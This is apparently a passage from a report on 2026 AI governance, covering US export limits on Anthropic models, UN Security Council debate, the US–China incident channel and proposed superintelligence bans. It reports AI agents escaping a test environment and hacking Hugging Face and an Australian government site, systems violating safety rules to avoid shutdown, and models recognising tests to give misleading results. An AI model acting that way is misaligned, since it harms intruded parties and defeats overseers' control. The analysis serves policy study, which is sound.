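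Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of its models, and Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the order as a continuation of that feud. The theory is plausible, but it does not easily explain why the government asked OpenAI to restrict a new model two weeks later.

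The problems in this dispute arose mostly because the department, the company and outside specialists disagreed about what one demonstration proved and had no agreed procedure for finding out. Mythos's abilities made the outcome more important, but the models did not deceive or outwit any official.

### Who lost access and how they reacted

Foreign governments had no warning and no right of appeal. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and is one of the few public bodies able to assess such models, lost access to Mythos 5. Other allied countries also lost access, according to Straight Arrow, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this weakened their cyber capabilities. Even parts of the NSA lost access, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes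 limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France five days after the order. President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). He was glad that US officials saw the danger in frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest, since American and European financial systems are connected. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes a proposal discussed at the summit to give broader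 access to "trusted partners", either countries or companies.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have free access to advanced AI so that they could protect their own infrastructure, according to *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ* on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, concluded that states should not depend on a few technology giants. He has a commercial interest in that view because Cohere sells an alternative, but the events of that week supported it.

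The G7 governments mostly asked to be on the access list. Few could do much else in the short term, because building a comparable model takes years of investment, and they could not judge whether the American concern was sound without the access they had just lost.

### Whether the result is a licensing system

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the terms again. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council notes that under this agreement Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations after the formal restriction ended.

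Meanwhile, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The framework promised in the executive order was ready by early August, but the White House kept it secret.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system for AI models. He made this case in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet, and decides who may have it early and when the public may have it. Conner says the administration was doing all three. The framework was voluntary on paper, but every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and would treat a request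 as an order. He fears that a president could use this power in secret to favour a friendly company or political party. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which the legal site Lawfare published in October, lists what the public still could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some conservatives reached a similar view. A June post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary programme had really been compulsory preapproval from the start.

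The administration can answer that section 3(c) remains true, because it rules out only a licensing power created by the executive order itself and does not affect any powers Commerce has under other laws. A developer that refused to show its model to the NSA would break no rule. OpenAI also called its limited launch a short-term step, and might have cooperated without Anthropic's example. One order and one request are weak evidence for a permanent system. Even so, Conner's description fits the events of June and July well, and the secrecy makes it hard for the government to show that he is wrong.

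Each side accepts part of the other's case. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law would protect American companies from arbitrary orders, but it would do much less for people in other countries, who would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

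### Encryption, satellites and what was new

Lutnick's order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The nearest legal precedent is the export controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long (about a trillion possible keys). Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with weak encryption for foreigners and one with strong encryption for Americans.

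The policy worked badly. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the weak version in about eight days. Volunteers got round the rules for one popular encryption program by printing its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad and scan. By 1999 a survey at George Washington University had counted about 800 encryption products made outside the United States. Washington dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

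Companies at least knew where they stood under those rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's methods of assessment secret. She wants an equivalent for AI. It would be hard to write because, while anyone can count the bits in a key, a model's hacking ability shows up only in tests, and a clever prompt can reveal more of it after release. Export control relied on officials being able to specify in advance what makes a product dangerous, but with Fable 5 they were reacting to a demonstration.

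The government also had more power over the models than it ever had over encryption. A copy of an encryption program kept working whatever the government later decided, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its models from existing users in an evening. The government loses that power once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Chinese companies routinely publish theirs. In July, US government evaluators judged one such model, GLM-5.2, to be about six months behind the best American models. An American order can therefore perhaps keep a given level of ability from foreigners for months, but probably not for years.

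Satellite navigation is a closer parallel for dependence on a service that one government controls. The US military deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, partly to escape this dependence. Galileo began offering services in 2016.

Depending on a foreign power for an important technology therefore has precedents. The combination may be new, in that the old remedies do not work well together. Publishing a threshold reassured encryption companies, but nobody yet has a reliable one for AI. Building a rival system freed Europe from GPS, which changed slowly enough for a late competitor to catch up. A government that started on its own frontier model after the June order would be trying to match models that improve every few months, and it would need American or Chinese models to defend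 its networks in the meantime.

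## The UN Security Council and the US–China agreement of September 2026

In June the United States controlled two AI models on its own. On 23 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked the UN Security Council for international rules, but the United States refused to accept a global regulator. By the end of that week President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Washington to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

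### What the UN had built beforehand

The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, passed resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The resolution set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where all governments can discuss what to do. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. They were still an advance on three earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, which produced only non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

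Some experts wanted much more. In 2025 a group led by the futurist Jerome Glenn advised the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents. The group proposed a UN convention on AGI, an observatory to watch for its arrival, a system for certifying that it is safe, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency, perhaps modeled on the IAEA. Resolution 79/325, adopted a few months later, includes neither the convention nor the agency.

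The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and serve as individuals. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. They presented the panel's first report on 1 July. According to a United Nations transcript, the members wrote it in about a month and a half. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree tend to settle on a middle position.

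At the same event, a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test models before release. The US government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 the night before. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has followed a similar rule since 1988. Most governments accept its science but still argue over who should cut emissions, so governments that agree on the facts about AI may still not agree on rules.

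The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess these models.

The panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the risk that governments will wait for evidence until it is too late to act. Its own report illustrates the problem, because the data ran only to May. Ressa mentioned a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by the month of the Security Council session Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65%, although it used tools and the two scores may not be strictly comparable. The dilemma predates AI. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology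 is young enough to change easily, people cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change.

The panel found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Researchers usually design such tests to provoke misbehavior, so the results show that it can happen, but not how often it would. The panel addressed loss of control again in a separate brief in September.

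### What the Security Council heard

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. France convened the session on 23 September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Bengio told the 15 members that they faced an "unprecedented threat", according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The Indian Express article of the same title includes a longer version of the quotation, in which he added that no member could contain the threat alone and that it did not stop at borders.

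Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions that people no longer understood. He wanted governments that answer to the public to help make the most important choices, which he said laboratories in San Francisco should not make alone. Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, was more specific. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists his requests:

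- agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons
- common standards for testing models
- better methods of evaluation and verification
- an international system for reporting serious safety incidents

International law already covers much of the request on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, whatever tools people use to design them, and in 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to outlaw private attempts to make them. A new agreement would matter mainly if it made AI developers responsible when their models help people make these weapons.

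Incident reporting also has a good precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It applies when radioactive material could cross a border and affect another state. Common testing standards would be much harder to agree on. In June, Anthropic and the US government could not agree on what one demonstration with Fable 5 proved.

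Governments other than the United States mostly wanted more international action, but their proposals were less specific than Amodei's. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency arrangements and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted countries to give development and security equal weight, which is compatible with building AI as fast as possible.

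The companies had their own interests. Large developers can afford expensive tests more easily than small competitors, and one international standard would be simpler for them than dozens of national ones. But Altman and Amodei were also inviting scrutiny of their own products, and Bengio, who does not sell a frontier model, gave a similar warning.

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an agreement or any common limit on the pace of AI development. The Council's debate on AI a year earlier had also ended without either.

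### Why the United States refused

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. He mainly argued that Americans should live under laws made by their own representatives, and that people in other nations should too. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", almost the same words Trump had used before the General Assembly a day earlier.

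Kratsios also doubted that the UN was competent to regulate AI. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he wanted international bodies to help states build their own expertise. In July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said almost the same thing when he welcomed the panel's report: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations). Guterres concluded that governments should learn together and then act together, while Kratsios concluded that regulation should remain national. The panel's report partly supports Kratsios, since it describes the institutions for independently assessing AI as embryonic. But the report also weakens his alternative, because most national governments lack the expertise too.

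His other concern was growth. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies may build things without asking first. In February he told an audience in India that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The American position was therefore set well before the summer incidents that alarmed other governments, and those incidents did not change it.

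The United States did not reject all oversight. Kratsios told the Council that officials were working with developers to test new models and had set up clearinghouses where companies coordinate fixes for software flaws. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and a new "Super Intelligence Force" to carry it out. Under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, and foreign governments would have no obvious say in it.

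Kratsios spent much of his speech opposing a world regulator, though Amodei had not asked for one. The remark that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance," quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, may explain why. He seems to have feared that small commitments would lead to larger ones, which is what campaigners for limits on AI, such as ControlAI, hope will happen.

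### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi came to the White House the day after the Council session. The White House published the results of the meeting on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the two main points: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described both in similar terms. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

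Commentators compared the AI channel with the Cold War hotline, but the agreement left out details it needed to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

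Economic officials have led the AI talks so far. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first AI dialogue in September, and the two governments are preparing the next one within their trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. This arrangement has advantages because the two men meet often and have their presidents' confidence. But a dispute over tariffs or computer chips could delay talks about safety, and neither man runs the agencies that would detect an intrusion.

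The presidents described their aims differently. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that it led China by a year or more and that he saw no reason to share technology with a country that was behind.

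The White House also announced that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Trump had introduced the name at the UN on 22 September because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement still used "AI". In November, 凤凰网's report on Bessent's plans, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), put the new term in quotation marks.

The change of name could cause trouble because "superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning. Yeni Şafak explained the American term as frontier AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, uses SI for AI in general, then discusses an essay by Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, about superintelligence in the older sense. A member of Congress quoted in the same article wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". If a treaty used the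 word without defining it, the parties could disagree about whether it covered existing software such as translation apps or only machines that nobody has built.

### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

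The results were modest. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for stable relations in general. Xi repeated that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The published accounts still did not define an incident or specify who would answer a call.

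Trump's position was unclear. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told APEC leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety and would work on them together. These statements are consistent if he objects only to rules that other countries could impose on the United States.

Bessent later reported a more substantial result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. An oral understanding can still influence two presidents who trust each other, but their officers cannot follow a rule that nobody has written down, and their successors may never have heard of it.

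Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely. Bessent openly disagreed with Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip controls, and Guo said Chinese officials did not know whom in Washington they could talk to. The two governments had nevertheless scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November.

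### When an agent's act looks like an attack

Events earlier in 2026 had already shown the two governments what an AI incident might look like. Some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used AI to defend itself. It chose a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions on what they would do.

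In June an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website and accessed non-public files. According to RMF24, the site was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about the incident on the day of the Council session. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government site.

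Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asking what would happen if an agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Investigators have always had trouble working out who carried out a cyberattack. When an AI agent breaks into a system, they may quickly identify the company it came from and still not know whether anyone intended the intrusion. In the past, they could learn a lot about intent from how a program behaved. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did its harm only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so analysts could infer that somebody had built it for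 that target.

An AI agent makes this inference much weaker because it can find a weakness, exploit it and pick out valuable files without anyone having asked it to. Its purposeful behaviour may therefore not reflect any person's intentions. Crisis diplomacy depends on the human ability to judge a rival's intentions from its actions. That ability did not fail in the Australian case, because the two countries trusted each other and the company admitted what had happened, but it could easily fail between the United States and China.

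Intention and control also matter in international law. A state is responsible for what a private company does if the state directed or controlled the act. Otherwise, it is usually at fault only if it failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Washington could therefore say that it never told OpenAI to enter a Chinese network, but it would have to prove that it gave no such order.

The best evidence would be the instructions the company gave the agent and a log of every step the agent took. The company could also run the agent again under the same conditions to see whether it did the same thing. The accused government could have the agent shut down, help the victim repair the damage and pay compensation. None of this would be conclusive. Engineers can edit logs, and an agent may behave differently on a second run. Foreign inspectors would also need access to a frontier model and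 perhaps to secret networks, which neither government would readily give.

Once people know that agents sometimes escape, a government that orders an intrusion can also more believably blame a runaway agent. The victim may then disbelieve a government whose agent really did escape, because a dishonest government would give the same explanation.

A quick warning would help with this. A government that reports an escaped agent before the victim notices it gives up the main advantage of a secret attack, so its explanation deserves more trust than one it offers after getting caught. This is the strongest argument for the channel. The channel works only if the developer notices the escape and tells its own government at once, so the two countries would also need domestic reporting rules.

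In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its weapons and create a risk of nuclear war, and to make every effort to render the weapon harmless. The duty depended on what had happened, so neither side had to settle who intended it before reporting. An AI channel could define incidents the same way, for example as any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's power grid. However, a company may not know that one of its agents has escaped or how many copies are running, whereas armed forces keep track of their warheads.

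Diplomacy can also fail over disputed intentions when no AI is involved. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a weather balloon that the wind had blown off course, while the United States said it was spying and shot it down. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. The balloon was slow and visible, and the two governments had days to discuss it. An AI agent could do its damage before officials from the two countries were able to talk.

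### Sovereignty and harm across borders

The sovereignty argument is strongest as an objection to giving the UN direct power over companies. American voters can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they could not remove an international regulator. If the regulator answered to the Security Council, Russia and China would have vetoes over its decisions. A mistaken rule would also apply everywhere, so no country could try a different rule and show that it worked better.

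Kratsios's advice that other nations legislate for their own people is much less helpful to a country like Australia. Its parliament can make hacking a crime but cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or decide how securely OpenAI must confine its agents. An agent that enters the Australian government's computers harms Australia's sovereignty too.

International law has long dealt with this problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a metal smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal awarded the United States compensation and set operating rules for the smelter. It ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The principle the United States won in that case applies to Australia's position in 2026.

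The Trail case supports duties to prevent harm, to stop it and to pay for it. It provides less support for a global regulator, since two governments and a tribunal settled the dispute without one. The argument for going further is that some harms from AI, especially from loss of control, could be too large or too permanent for compensation. If Bengio is right about the danger, other countries need a say before the harm occurs, because afterwards there may be nobody to sue. Duties like those in the Trail case may be enough if the danger is small. Governments have to choose a policy even though the panel's evidence is not yet good enough to settle the question.

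The United States has accepted more of the argument from cross-border harm than its speech to the Council suggested. Amodei asked for a way to report serious incidents and for common testing standards. Two days later the United States agreed to an incident channel with China, and Bessent then proposed exchanging methods for testing models. The administration was apparently willing to discuss these measures with a rival that could do it serious harm, but not to accept a body in which every country had a say.

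A purely bilateral channel, however, would cover neither of the known intrusions, because Hugging Face is an American company and the other victim was Australia. A reporting convention like the one adopted after Chernobyl would cover countries such as Australia without creating a regulator or giving anyone a veto over American law. Kratsios's arguments about democracy and competence provide little reason to reject such a convention, although his worry about drift might be a reason to.

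### Which obstacles come from AI

Great-power politics is enough to explain why the Council agreed on nothing. The country with the lead did not want limits, and any permanent member can block the Council. The size of the lead is uncertain. Trump spoke of a year or more, but in July his own government's evaluators had judged one Chinese model to be about six months behind. Chan thinks Trump's confidence gave him more freedom to approve talks with China. It also gave him less reason to offer anything in them. The quarrels over tariffs and chips and the rivalry between Bessent and Lutnick are also ordinary politics, and better methods for understanding AI would not have removed them.

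The difficulty of proving an accident comes much more from AI itself, and friendly governments would face it too, though they would be more patient with each other. Private control of the evidence makes it worse, because a president calling another leader could give only the assurances that the developer's engineers had given him. Governments have often had to explain the conduct of pilots, soldiers and companies they did not fully control, and they used to do so by questioning the people involved to find out what they had meant to do. Investigators can question an AI agent too, but the panel warns that leading systems can recognise when they are being tested and produce misleading results, so an agent's answers would be weak evidence.

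The promise to keep AI under human control raises another difficulty that the negotiators of 1946 did not face. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew how to refrain from building a bomb, even though neither trusted the other to do so. Xi wants AI to stay under human control "always", and Bessent wants human judgement in command, but the panel found that nobody has a reliable way to guarantee this for highly autonomous systems. Either government could make the promise sincerely and break it without knowing. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory had followed agreed precautions but could not yet certify that the precautions were enough.

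## Draft treaties and laws to prohibit superintelligence

Some researchers and politicians want governments to ban the most capable AI systems because nobody can yet guarantee human control of highly autonomous AI. Under a ban, inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone was building a superintelligence, rather than judge whether it was safe. That task is closer to the work arms inspectors already do.

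In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it within a few months. The statement is only one sentence long, so it doesn't specify how governments would enforce the ban or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

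In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a much fuller proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before building it. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

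### What the draft treaty forbids

Under the draft treaty, each state would promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the treaty relies on limits that inspectors can measure. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

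The treaty's main limit is on training compute. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

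These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues wanted a safety margin because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. States have sometimes accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

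Governments would also have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking looks feasible because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print them.

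The most controversial articles restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites or improve AI chips. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching any research the treaty's staff classed as prohibited. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

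Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA. Neither precedent is very close. The Asilomar rules were voluntary, and nuclear weapons research took place mostly in government laboratories, whereas about 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course in machine learning.

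### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto a decision. A member state could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so as drafted either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

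Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto from the atomic plan in 1946. It matters less in this treaty because enforcement does not depend on the Council. The American and Chinese intelligence agencies would each make their own checks and receive all the data the treaty's inspectors collected. Any member with credible evidence of a breach could take "Protective Actions". These would normally follow sanctions and could include sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing its chips or, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

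A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after someone had bombed its territory. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, strong states attacked a much weaker one, so these examples provide almost no evidence about what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China.

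To leave the treaty, a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are a response to North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for these measures does not exist. They suggest starting with official hotlines and information exchanges, and adding limits later. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. But neither government has accepted any limit on training, and the United States rejects global control of AI in principle.

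### The American bill

A national law would not need China's consent. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in Congress later that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The British MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar law.

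The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the department's head would adjust this threshold every year. After the pause, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced system. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

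The bill also covers "precursor" traits, meaning abilities that might lead to superintelligence or loss of control. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the examples of subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar has stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models without human input.

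Both versions of the bill were still in committee in the autumn. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and one of the bill's original sponsors wants it at the top of the agenda on the first day. But Trump could veto it, and he said of AI at the UN in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

### Whether the ban would catch existing AI

Critics object that nobody can say what the bill prohibits. Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. He instead favors enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft when people use AI to commit these crimes.

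The sponsors' own wording supports part of his case. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That is roughly AGI, a much lower bar than superintelligence. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they had changed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

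The new definition is better, but it is still hard to apply to AI that is far better than people at mathematics but worse at office work. A court would have to decide which domains count and how many make up "most". This vagueness is a serious fault in a law that could send people to prison. The draft treaty mostly avoids the problem because its limit is based on the number of operations used in training, which an engineer can count before a run begins. The bill's pause has the same advantage, but its permanent ban does not.

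Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the precursor traits they want to ban. To justify the law, Sanders's office cited incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers without permission. If the ability to do that makes a system illegal, the law would ban some of today's leading models.

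Supporters can reply that the new department would not have to destroy these models. According to the sponsors' summary, it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But removing them without damaging useful ones may be difficult, because some capabilities are both. For example, programmers routinely look for flaws in code, the ability at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, and attackers do the same before exploiting them.

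The pause might make existing models less safe. The Standard reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Without an exception for repairs, a company that discovered a way around its model's safeguards could not retrain the model to resist it.

### How inspectors could check

Large data centres are easy to find because they occupy big sites, give off heat and use as much electricity as a small city. Smaller ones are much harder. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the treaty's limit, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed:

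| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily inspectors could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | probably easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | with difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | with great difficulty |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might never find it. Sales records, informants and police work would help, but many chips have already left the legal market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a treaty took effect today, its register would be missing enough chips for a serious secret project.

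Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is doing. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables that let finished models run but make large training runs impractical. This works with the training methods of 2025, but researchers might find ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

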